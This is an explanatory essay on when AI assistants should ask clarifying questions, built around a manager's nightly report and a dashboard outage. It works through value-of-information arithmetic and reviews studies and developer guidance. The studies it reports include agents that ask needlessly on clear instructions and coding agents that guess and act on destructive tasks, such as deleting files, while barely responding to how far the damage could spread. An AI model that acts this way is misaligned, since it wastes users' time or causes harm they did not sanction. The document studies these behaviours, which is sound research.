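So far the assistant has asked about one consequence at a time. It could instead describe a complete run and see how she reacts. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which studies how a robot can learn a user's goals by asking, gives a reason to prefer narrow questions. When two options differ in many ways, some differences favour one and some the other, and the user may struggle to decide which is better overall. The paper proposes letting the user adjust a few features and see how the robot's behaviour changes.

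The ReSHAPE study argues for showing users whole plans. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent a simulated user's travel request, such as a trip with restaurants rated at least 3.8. The user would also accept some plans that broke the stated conditions, perhaps with lower-rated restaurants if the meals were much cheaper. The agent could get up to ten pieces of feedback, each by asking about a single attribute or showing a plan, and use them to revise the conditions. A separate program then chose a trip that met the revised conditions.

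The table gives results for 88 requests with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The middle columns give more weight to plans the user would strongly like or dislike.

| How the agent revised the conditions | Acceptable plans that the conditions allowed | Allowed plans that were acceptable | Final trip accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Asked about one attribute at a time | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% |
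| Revised without the user | 22.9% | 6.9% | 19% |
| Showed single plans that broke the conditions | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% |
| Showed pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 28.6% | 14.6% | 26% |

Showing users plans worked clearly better than asking them questions, and did so again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the agent could ask only whether the user wanted more or less of something, or whether it mattered. In one task, the user would have accepted restaurants with longer lists of cuisines if the meals were cheap. The agent asked all ten of its questions, learned among other things that the user generally preferred fewer cuisines, and changed nothing. It had no way to ask what the user would give up for a cheaper meal. The study didn't test questions about trade-offs, such as "How much longer would you wait to avoid it?"

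The simulated user could also accept a plan reluctantly. It said it would go ahead with one trip, though "the restaurant ratings are a bit lower than what I'd normally look for". This showed, without a question about ratings, that the user accepted the lower ratings but didn't want them. Such remarks are easy to misread, however. The user accepted another plan but complained about the cuisine, because two of the restaurants served fast food. The agent raised the budget limit by six dollars, because that plan had cost $1,406 instead of $1,400. It went on relaxing the budget and the number of cuisines separately, and never recorded which good features had made up for which bad ones. The manager's assistant would make the same mistake if the manager accepted an outage in a plan that had the report ready by three, and the assistant then assumed that she would accept one in any plan.

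The study can't show whether seeing plans changes what people want, because the simulated user's preferences were fixed. Zhang and colleagues checked the simulated user's choices against those of 20 students, who agreed with it 76% of the time, but the students were judging for a traveller described to them, not for themselves.

Under the rule for reluctance, the simulated user expresses a reservation about an acceptable plan only if its drawbacks outweigh the margin by which it passes. Suppose the manager reacted the same way and accepted any plan that was better than no report. If the report is worth 10 and the outage is a loss of 3, the plan passes by 7, so she accepts it without comment. If the outage is a loss of 6, the plan passes by 4, and she mentions the outage. Real people don't follow this formula, but a busy manager may well keep quiet about a modest drawback when she is getting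 what she needs. After she accepts a plan, the assistant can ask, "What do you like least about it?"

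## When a question is worth asking

Even a well-designed question requires the manager to stop what she is doing, work out what the assistant means and reply. If she has gone to bed, the job may have to wait until she wakes up. Her answer helps only if it leads the assistant to do something better than it would have done anyway. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after getting an answer instead of before, and an assistant should ask when that gain outweighs the effort and delay of asking.

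### Two ways to run the report

Suppose the assistant has two ways to finish the report by six. Plan A runs at full speed and takes the dashboard down for an hour. Plan B keeps the dashboard up but runs slower, which leaves less time to fix mistakes. The table shows illustrative numbers for what each plan is worth to the manager.

| The manager | Probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent to the outage | 60% | 10 | 8 |
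| Accepts it reluctantly | 40% | 3 | 8 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, plan A has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. Plan B is worth 8 whatever her attitude, so the assistant should choose it. If the assistant asks and she answers truthfully, it can run plan A for an indifferent manager and plan B for a reluctant one. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the question is worth 1.2. The assistant should ask if the trouble to her is 0.5, but not if it is 2.

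Now suppose that half of the reluctant managers politely say they don't mind. The assistant then hears "I don't mind" from 80% of managers, a quarter of whom are reluctant. Plan A is worth 8.25 on average to the managers who give that answer, barely more than plan B. The expected value with the question falls to 8.2, so the question is worth only 0.2.

If *f* is the share of reluctant managers who hide their dislike, the question is worth 1.2 − 2*f* when *f* is below 60%. Above that, it is worth nothing, because an assistant that accounts for *f* would run plan B whatever she said. With *f* at 80%, an assistant that believed every answer would average 7.6, compared with 8 if it had never asked. The assistant has to guess *f* from what it knows about her.

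### Asking, acting or leaving things alone

Researchers made this comparison long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for programs that share the initiative with their users. One is to use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, while considering the risk of bothering the user needlessly. The paper's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened and offered to find a date in her calendar.

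LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a classifier that its developers had first trained on about 1,000 messages. It could do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Opening the calendar was the best option if she wanted it and the worst if she didn't. Asking was a little slower if she wanted the calendar, but less of a nuisance if she didn't. LookOut therefore did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in the middle, and opened the calendar when it was high.

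The manager's assistant can find its own limits in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that she is indifferent to the outage, and suppose that she answers truthfully and that asking costs 0.5. The three options are worth:

- Run plan B: 8
- Ask: 10*p* + 8(1 − *p*) − 0.5 = 7.5 + 2*p*
- Run plan A: 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 7*p*

The assistant should ask when *p* is between 25% and 90%, run plan B without asking when *p* is lower, and run plan A without asking when *p* is higher. If the penalty for asking doubles to 1, the range for asking shrinks to between 50% and 80%. If the penalty rises above about 1.43, the assistant should never ask.

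How much a question disrupts the user depends on what they are doing. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long emails before they were ready for an offer of help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when an email was long. If a user ignored a question, the program withdrew it after a while. Similarly, a message to the manager at nine in the evening, while she is still at her desk, is much less disruptive than one that wakes her at three.

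Horvitz assigned a value to asking directly. Research on preference elicitation, the study of how to learn what people want by questioning them, instead derives the value from the decisions that different answers would lead to. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, build on both traditions. They write the value of a question as

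V(*a* | *h*) = E[max over *y* of E(U(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*)] − max over *y* of E(U(*y*) | *h*)

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the answer, *y* is a result the assistant could produce and U(*y*) is its value to the user. The outer E averages over the answers the user might give. In the manager's case, the two terms are 9.2 and 8. The formula leaves out the downside of asking, so the assistant must still weigh the result against it.

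A question can also be useful because it makes a later question possible, a point M R and colleagues draw from earlier work by Craig Boutilier and others. Asking the manager who looks at the dashboard at night may not change the plan by itself. But if the manager names someone, the assistant can ask that person whether an hour's outage would matter.

### What raises and lowers the value

A question is worthless if every likely answer leads to the same plan. In the example, the assistant would run plan B without an answer, so asking helps only if it learns that the manager is indifferent and switches to plan A. There is a 60% chance of a switch, which would gain 2, so the question is worth the same 1.2. If only 10% of managers were indifferent, it would be worth 0.2. Once a manager has said she would rather keep the dashboard up, asking how strongly she feels is also pointless, because the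 assistant will run plan B whatever she answers.

The assistant should therefore look for a plan that suits every attitude before it writes to her. If a spare copy of the database allows a run that is worth 10 to both managers, there is nothing to ask. Even a run worth 9.5 to both reduces the value of the question to 0.3, because the assistant could improve on it only by half a point, and only for the indifferent manager. (A manager who secretly wanted the outage would still lose her test, but she is rare, and she could have said so.)

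The risk of irreversible harm does not always make a question more valuable. Suppose plan A would also erase a week of figures that nobody could recover. The indifferent manager has her own copy, so the plan is still worth 10 to her, but to the other manager it is now worth −100. With the original probabilities, a truthful answer is still worth 1.2, because the assistant would have chosen plan B without asking and avoided the loss anyway.

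The severity of the possible harm matters when the assistant is nearly sure that it may go ahead. If 99% of managers are indifferent, a question about an ordinary outage is worth only 0.05, but a question about a deletion that would permanently erase the figures of the other 1% is worth about 1.08. The assistant may therefore be right to skip the question about the outage but wrong to skip the one about the deletion, even if it is equally confident in both cases.

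The answer also has to be more reliable when a mistake could be disastrous. With the original probabilities and a loss of 100, asking has no value if more than about 3% of the managers who would mind say that they don't. A quick "fine by me" is therefore too weak to justify deleting the figures. The assistant would have to tell the manager exactly what the job will erase and ask whether she has a copy.

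Repeated questions make answers less reliable. A manager who has already answered five messages this evening may approve the sixth without reading it, and an automatic approval has the same effect as a polite one. Suppose each unnecessary question raises the share of reluctant managers who approve automatically by five percentage points. By the formula above, each one would then lower the value of every later question about an outage by 0.1. An assistant that asks which folder to use for temporary files may therefore make the manager's later answers less reliable, as well as taking a few seconds of her time.

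These calculations leave out any consequence the assistant hasn't foreseen. If it doesn't know that the job affects the dashboard, it will see no reason to ask about the dashboard. Checking what the job does may then be more useful than writing to the manager, and it doesn't interrupt her.

### Alternatives to waiting for an answer

Instead of asking, the assistant can state an assumption and proceed: "I'll use the slower run so the dashboard stays up. Tell me if you'd rather have the faster one." The manager only has to reply if she disagrees.

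It matters which plan the assistant announces. The table assumes that half of all managers read the message in time, and that those who do reply honestly if they need to. It uses the original values and leaves out the trouble of reading and replying.

| What the assistant does | Managers who have to reply | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs plan B without a message | None | 8.0 |
| Announces plan A and runs it unless she objects | 20% | 8.2 |
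| Announces plan B and runs it unless she objects | 30% | 8.6 |
| Asks, and runs plan B if she doesn't reply | 50% | 8.6 |

Announcing plan B does as well as asking and requires fewer replies. Announcing plan A does worse because a reluctant manager who misses the message gets the outage. An assistant that announces a plan should therefore choose one that does little harm if nobody reads the announcement. Plan B may do slightly worse in practice than in the table, because an indifferent manager may not write back for a faster run she doesn't much want.

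The assistant can also begin with work that it can undo or that both plans need, such as collecting the day's figures. This gives the manager more time to reply. Plan B is slower, so if the assistant waits, there may be time only for plan A before the deadline. It should start plan B and switch if she asks for plan A.

Horvitz recommended a similar approach, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it displayed the most relevant week and let the user choose the day. It is difficult to judge which actions are really reversible. The manager's assistant can restart a dashboard in a minute, but if ambulance crews needed it during that minute, restarting it won't undo the harm.

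A third possibility is to report a side effect before causing it: "The job will take the dashboard down from four to five, and six people on the night shift use it." This is the best choice when the manager probably hasn't thought about the outage. She must still have time to stop the job, and the assistant needs a safe plan in case she doesn't reply. A report the next morning may help her write a better request, but the night shift will already have lost the dashboard for an hour.

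Reporting a plan also lets her correct misunderstandings that the assistant doesn't know it has. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) point out that users need a way to check what an agent has understood and what it plans to do, because it may misunderstand or ignore the goals they stated. They argue that this can help people correct misconceptions before the agent does something irrevocable. In one of their examples, an agent fixes a bug but removes an unrelated function. The agent might never have asked about that function, but a user who saw the proposed change could have noticed the removal.

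### Training a model to ask better questions

To use the rule, an assistant has to predict which missing information matters most. M R and colleagues trained a model to do this for image generation, where requests usually leave out most of what the picture should contain.

They started with detailed descriptions of photographs. One language model split each description into separate details, and another hid between 1 and 15 of them and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, could then question a simulated user, which was another language model that had the full description and was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that this description included.

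The researchers trained one version with patient simulated users, who answered every question, and another with impatient ones, who might stop early. The table shows how many of the hidden details each version recovered from 78 new descriptions. In the right-hand column, the assistant asked a patient user one question for each hidden detail.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Without questions | With questions |
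|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% |

Without questions, the trained versions did about as well as the untrained one, so training mainly improved how they asked, not how well they guessed. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were also impatient. In that test, the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, and the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

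The trained models also wrote longer questions and got longer answers, which probably explains part of the improvement. When the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions, the advantage was only 6 to 17 percentage points. But that adjustment may go too far, because a description that includes more of the missing details will be longer.

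The researchers then tested the untrained model and the one trained with patient users on 76 people, who each completed six rounds. In each round, a person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then produced one image.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
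| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one generated from the person's first request, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The trained model's gain was almost twice as large, but both gains were small, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher score doesn't prove people were more satisfied. The time saved is easier to interpret. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more.

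The study offers more evidence about which question to ask than about when to ask one. In the test with people, the assistant kept asking until the person stopped it. During training, the researchers or the simulated user's patience determined the number of questions, and the reward included no penalty for the user's trouble. Training therefore did little to teach the models when a question wasn't worth asking. When the trained models could decide when to stop, the share of hidden details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on average, mostly because they asked too few questions.

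The reward also treats every hidden detail as something the user wants, and weights them all equally. A red car in the background earns the same credit whether the user insists on red or would accept any colour. M R and colleagues also scored the results using a language model's estimates of how important each detail was, which made almost no difference. But they note that real tasks may involve changing preferences, variations the user would tolerate and choices she wants the assistant to make. The manager's request may involve all of these, so training on photographs wouldn't necessarily teach an assistant when to ask her about an outage.

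### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The version dated 27 October (OpenAI, 2025) gives more guidance on when a question is necessary. To avoid pursuing the wrong goal, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and ask "as appropriate". To reduce the impact of mistakes in carrying out a task, it should take steps such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty.

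This is close to the value-of-information rule, since only plan A depends on an assumption about the manager. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An agent following this advice could choose the folder for the temporary files without asking, but would need to be more careful with the dashboard.

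*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from "background desiderata", the implicit standards that a response should meet. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, the final goal is probably working code, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. A background standard might be that Claude shouldn't switch to another programming language.

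According to Anthropic, users might not mention these background standards even if asked about their final goals. The manager could answer "What are you trying to achieve?" with "A report by six" and not think to add that the dashboard should stay up. The assistant would have to ask about the dashboard specifically or assume she wants it to keep working.

The constitution says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It lists asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a habit that makes Claude annoying and less useful. It also says an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, which would apply to an assistant that waited all night for an answer and missed a deadline.

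Ambiguity and sensitivity to assumptions are different reasons to ask. A request may be ambiguous about which of two identical servers to use, but the choice makes no difference. "Get the nightly report finished by six" is clear, yet plan A could be a serious mistake if ambulance crews rely on the dashboard. An assistant that asked only about ambiguous wording would miss that risk. In practice the two companies' advice may lead to similar behaviour, since Anthropic also tells Claude to weigh how likely, severe, widespread and reversible a harm is, and to volunteer information the user would want. Both companies let the model judge whether a question is worth the interruption.

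The constitution also suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message, and choosing the best response to all of them. Its examples are requests that could be dangerous, but the method also suits the manager's request. With the original probabilities, 600 of the 1,000 managers would be indifferent to the outage and 400 would be reluctant, and the assistant would compare what each response was worth to the whole group.

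That comparison still includes only what the managers want. Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others whose interests Claude should consider, and wants Claude to avoid causing severe or irreversible harm even when a user asks for it. If ambulance crews need the dashboard, the assistant can't tell from the manager's "I don't mind" whether the crews would mind.

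## How often language models ask, and what their questions recover

To ask a useful question, an assistant has to notice that a request leaves something open, judge that the answer could change its plan, and ask about the right thing. Researchers test these abilities with underspecified requests, which leave open something the assistant must settle to carry them out well. They usually remove a detail from a complete request and let the assistant question a simulated user who still knows it, a method similar to the one M R and colleagues used with photographs.

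Suppose the manager's complete request is "Get the nightly report finished by six and save it as a spreadsheet", and the test version leaves out everything after "six". An assistant that asks which format she wants learns the missing detail. One that asks which font she likes learns nothing useful, and one that saves a PDF without asking gets the task wrong. A good test also includes complete requests, because otherwise an assistant that always asked would look ideal.

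### Asking, judging and recovering

IN3, a benchmark that Cheng Qian and colleagues published in 2024, includes both vague and clear instructions and lists what each vague one leaves out. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, used it to calculate three scores:

- The asking rate is the share of vague instructions on which the model asks something before it answers.
- Judgement accuracy is the share of all instructions on which the model makes the right choice, which is to ask if the instruction is vague and to go ahead if it is clear.
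- Recovery is the share of the missing details that the conversation settles before the final answer, with important details counting for more.

One model can have a higher asking rate than another but a lower judgement accuracy. In a test with 80 vague instructions and 20 clear ones, a model that asks every time has an asking rate of 100% on the vague instructions and a judgement accuracy of 80%. A model that asks on 70 of the vague instructions and none of the clear ones has an asking rate of 87.5% and an accuracy of 90%. Neither score depends on what the model asks, so a model could do well on both even if all its questions were about fonts and recovered nothing about what the person wants.

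### Training a model on what its questions change

CLEAT is a method for training a model to ask a question when the answer will help it do the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline. If it asks which airline the user prefers, it learns something about her but still can't tell which flight to book, whereas asking when she has to arrive may give it enough information to choose.

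The training relies on comparisons. At some point in a simulated conversation, the system lists up to six pieces of missing information. It then plays out the rest of the conversation five times from that same point. In two runs the model carries on as it likes, in two it first asks about one item on the list, and in the last it first asks about another. The value of a question about item *z* is

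value(*z*) = average score after asking about *z* − average score when the model carries on.

For example, if the model scores 0.5 and 0.7 when it continues without asking, and 0.7 and 0.9 when it first asks about the deadline, the question is worth 0.2.

A small predictor learns to estimate these values, so the finished system doesn't have to play out each conversation several times. From the same runs, the language model learns what to ask and how to use the answers. Asking becomes more valuable as the model gets better at using answers and less valuable as it gets better at managing without them, so Huang and colleagues keep measuring these values throughout training. When they stopped updating the predictor during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tried.

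This differs from the textbook value of information, which assumes that the assistant makes the best possible use of an answer. In one simulated conversation, a traveller said she wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied her phrase into a badly formed search, so her answer didn't help it. The trained model worked out what she meant and found an itinerary that suited her.

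In 2018, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III had already published a method that ranks questions by the value of their answers. CLAM, from 2023, asks when a request seems ambiguous enough, and STaR-GATE, from 2024, favours questions whose answers make a good personalised response more likely. Huang and colleagues included CLAM in their comparison. The table shows several methods' results on IN3 with the same small model, Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training or test runs.

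| Method | Judgement accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.74% | 54.26% |
| CLAM | 71.67% | 54.84% |
| Reward for learning about the user's goal | 66.67% | 53.71% |
| Reward for the final result only | 66.05% | 53.68% |
| Imitation of good examples | 77.47% | 63.22% |
| CLEAT | 83.95% | 67.58% |

Rewarding the model for learning about the user, or only for the final result, hardly improved its judgement of when to ask. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters instead of 4 billion reached 70.06%, so size alone didn't solve the problem. CLEAT's lead over imitation is less certain than its lead over the other methods, because the imitation method's accuracy varied by about five points between runs. All the methods in the table used a small model, so we can't infer from the figures how often the strongest current assistants ask.

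The trained model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate among the methods that Huang and colleagues plotted. Its accuracy across vague and clear instructions together was slightly lower, so it must have done worse on the clear ones. If half the instructions were clear, it correctly went ahead on about 82% of them. If only one in ten was clear, it correctly went ahead on about 69% and asked needlessly on the rest.

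Recovery was even lower. The model asked something on most vague instructions, but about a third of the missing detail, weighted by importance, remained unsettled. A weighted average can also hide a serious gap. Suppose the manager's request leaves out the file format, the recipients and the outage, which a researcher weights 3, 2 and 1. An assistant that asks only about the format and the recipients recovers 83% of the weighted detail, but it still takes down the night shift's dashboard because it didn't ask about the outage.

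The scores can also penalise sensible behaviour. One IN3 task asks for a program that averages data from a table but doesn't specify which column to use. The untrained model always used the first column. In one run, the trained model asked no questions and wrote a program that lets the user name the column. That is a good way to avoid a question, because the program works whichever column the user wants. But judgement accuracy counts it as a mistake, because the model is required to ask whenever the instruction is vague.

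A model can give the right final answer without finding out what information was missing. On AskMind, a set of problems with a necessary fact removed, the CLEAT model answered 48.37% correctly but settled every missing point in only 34.87%. When it answered correctly without settling every point, it may have guessed well or not needed the missing fact. Similarly, an assistant may keep the dashboard up because it happens to use a slow server, without knowing that this is what the manager wanted.

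### Research agents that rarely ask

The CLEAT researchers trained the model to ask clarifying questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents without warning them that a request might be incomplete. These agents search the web for sources and write long reports with citations.

To find out what people leave out of their questions, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of these agents. When an answer disappointed the junior researchers, they rewrote the question. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version included information that was missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which comparisons to make. Some lacked more than one of these.

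Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. The table shows how three agents responded to the questions after all their limits, terms and preferences were removed. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
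| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

In almost every case, the most common response was to answer as if nothing were missing. The exception was DR Tulu-8B on one benchmark, where it stated an assumption slightly more often. GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions far more often than the two agents trained specifically for research. It used the same framework and tools as DR Tulu, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

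The agents almost never asked questions when only the preferences were missing. DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR never did, and GPT-5.4 did at most 2.1% of the time. This may be reasonable for preferences, because leaving them out harmed the answers less than leaving out limits or terms, but the agents asked just as rarely when only the limits were missing.

On the ResearchQA benchmark, when all the details were left out of the questions, the average score of DR Tulu's reports fell from 0.79 to 0.29, GPT-5.4's from 0.61 to 0.22 and Tongyi-DR's from 0.84 to 0.33. The judge scored each report against the complete question, so a good report on a broader topic could still score low. One question was about using a drug to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

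Where Wen and colleagues could check citations, they found no significant change in how often the cited sources supported the claims. A reader would therefore have trouble noticing that the report answered a different question, because it would look as well supported as before.

Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, which would explain the difference even if stating assumptions does no harm. Stating an assumption also lets the user read it and object, a benefit the score doesn't measure. But when a long report takes many searches, the user would be better off seeing the assumption before the work begins.

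### Questions that point at a picture

Missing information has less effect when the assistant can find some of it elsewhere. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures in Korean online communities. One person had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove "this", meaning the metal part that was left. The researchers wrote a second version of each question that spelled out what the person meant, and gave both versions to models that can read images.

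GPT-5's average score rose from 48.0% on the original questions to 57.6% on the explicit ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5% to 56.7%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano doubled its score, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search didn't fully make up for the vague wording, since GPT-5 scored 55.6% with search on the original questions, still less than it scored without search on the explicit ones. In a small English test, scores rose by 3.2 to 6.6 points, compared with 7.8 to 21.7 in Korean.

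Clarifying questions might not recover all of these gains. Choi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, write the explicit versions using the picture and a search engine to check names, and people then corrected them. In one case, the original question was whether there were more than three baby dragons to find, and the explicit version named the game and the character who sets the task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-5.1 recognising what was in the picture. A user who didn't know the name of a part couldn't have supplied it even if the assistant had asked.

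The study shows that people's ordinary questions can be much harder for a model than the tidy ones in most benchmarks, and that a larger model fills in more of the missing details. It also didn't test whether the models would ask for clarification.

### Coding agents that ask when told to

Coding agents offer a clearer measure of what questions recover, because researchers can run the finished program. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit. It then has to write the software without further help.

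The table shows how often two models passed all the tests for a task, depending on what they could find out.

| Model | Couldn't ask | Could ask | Received every requirement at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking raised the chance of success from almost none to a reasonable one. But Luna gained only 62% of what it could have gained from complete requirements, and GLM-5.3 Flash only 52%. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models in the main comparison, passed 67% of the tasks after asking.

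Li and colleagues also questioned each agent about the requirements, in a separate run so that the questions couldn't help it write the software. Astra scored 87.5% and Luna scored 71.8%. Agents sometimes misunderstood the client. Depending on the model, they gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the original request had hidden and the client had then fully explained.

The agents in SWE-Clar had instructions to clarify important details, so it measures how well they ask, not whether they would ask without being told to. *ClarEval* (2026) removes information from clear programming problems and also tells the agent to ask if an instruction is ambiguous or lacks critical details.

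*Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains models to ask about software tasks, warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. The model also has to read any irrelevant or unusable answers, which can offset what it gains from the useful ones. SWE-Clar doesn't limit the number of questions, so an agent loses nothing there by asking a simulated client about every minor detail.

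### Asking about the target but not the damage

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, come closest to testing whether agents ask about consequences. They wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, and worded each one 32 ways. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action and identify its target, and in how far the damage from a mistake would spread. For instance, a request may name a specific file or refer only to "the old one", and may concern a test system or one that customers use.

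Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models and different frameworks, with the usual confirmation prompts switched off. The share of runs in which the model asked a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5% across the combinations. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both frameworks it was tested in, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. The framework mattered too. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. The researchers suspect that Codex makes it easier for a model to ask the user a question.

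All five combinations asked more often as the target became less clear. An agent that sees three old files, for example, can ask which one the user means. But they still often guessed. In runs where an agent acted, it did exactly what the user intended 67.9% of the time when the request named the target precisely, and 8.6% of the time when the target was vaguest.

The extent of the possible damage made much less difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the asking rate rose only from 42.0% to 47.1%. Most of the wordings were unclear in some way, so a careful agent should have responded more strongly to the risk, even though higher stakes don't always make a question more valuable.

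Such agents would probably ask the manager few questions. They ask mainly when they can't find the target, and here the target is clear because there is only one report and one dashboard. Her request doesn't say how she feels about the outage, but they would have no reason to ask.

### What the hidden details are

In all these tests, the missing information is a detail that the user could add to the request, such as a travel date, a number in a mathematics problem, the name of a file, or a rule about which cancelled orders qualify for a refund. That detail is enough to determine what the assistant should do.

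An attitude to a consequence is different because it may not appear in the instructions. If a researcher turned the manager's request into a test of this kind, the hidden detail would probably be "The dashboard may go down for an hour." An assistant that asked "Is an hour's outage acceptable?" would recover the detail and get full marks, though it had learned only that it had permission.

The travel tasks in CLEAT include preferences, such as which kind of car someone likes, but these concern what the user is asking for, not what she would accept to get it. Ji and colleagues vary how much damage an action could do, but each task has one correct action, whichever wording the agent receives. Their benchmark doesn't include two users who send the same request but want different things to happen to the dashboard.

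So none of these scores shows whether a model can tell a consequence someone wants from one they merely accept. A model could score 100% on all of them and still switch off the dashboard after the report was finished, because the manager had said an outage was fine.

To test the difference, researchers would have to hide the manager's ranking of the outcomes from the assistant, instead of a fact, much as in the earlier test for readers of the manager's message. The simulated managers would all call an outage acceptable but differ on whether they wanted one, and the assistant would find a way to finish the report with the dashboard up. It would then learn nothing by asking whether an outage was allowed, but a lot by asking which run the manager preferred.

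CLEAT might have trouble learning to ask that question, because it chooses a missing piece of information from a list and inserts it into a fixed sentence that begins "Could you tell me". This works for a date or a budget, but it is an awkward way to offer someone a choice between two runs and assure her that both will be ready by six.

### Simulated users and real ones

The people in these tests are also easier to question than the manager. In SWE-Clar, the simulated client is given all the requirements before the conversation starts. A second model, the supervisor, checks each reply and sends it back if it is inaccurate or incomplete, or if it goes beyond the question. A real client could answer "fine by me" without reading the question, and no supervisor would check her reply.

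Li and colleagues built the task from messages that real clients and freelancers had written to each other. Where a client changed her mind, they kept only the final version of the requirement, which makes the task fair to the agent but also removes the client's indecision. The simulated client can also reveal every requirement at the start. In the real conversations where some requirements came up after the first request, an average of 69% of those appeared in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, perhaps because nobody had asked or because the client hadn't yet thought of them.

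Simulated users aren't always so straightforward. The traveller who talked about airline logos expressed her wish indirectly, and some of the simulated users in CLEAT start with a false belief that the assistant has to correct. M R and colleagues trained their models with impatient users who might stop answering. Huang and colleagues cite recent benchmarks that introduce miscommunication and changing intentions. Still, speaking indirectly or losing patience is different from saying you don't mind when you do. The traveller wanted the assistant to understand her, unlike the manager who is secretly testing her dashboard.

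Truthful simulated users can make a question look more valuable than it is. In the earlier illustrative figures, asking about the outage was worth 1.2 if every manager answered truthfully, but only 0.2 if half of the reluctant ones politely hid their dislike. A model trained by CLEAT's method on truthful managers would learn the higher value. If the question caused the manager trouble worth 0.5, the model would still ask, even though it would do better to keep the dashboard up without asking. It would also believe the polite answers and take the dashboard down for managers who didn't want to lose it.

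Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown their method works with real users. Training with real people would be difficult because the method returns to the same point in a conversation to try several continuations, and a person can't forget the answers they gave in an earlier one. M R and colleagues tested their models on 76 people, but each of them was looking at the photograph that the assistant had to match, so they had a definite target and no reason to hide it.

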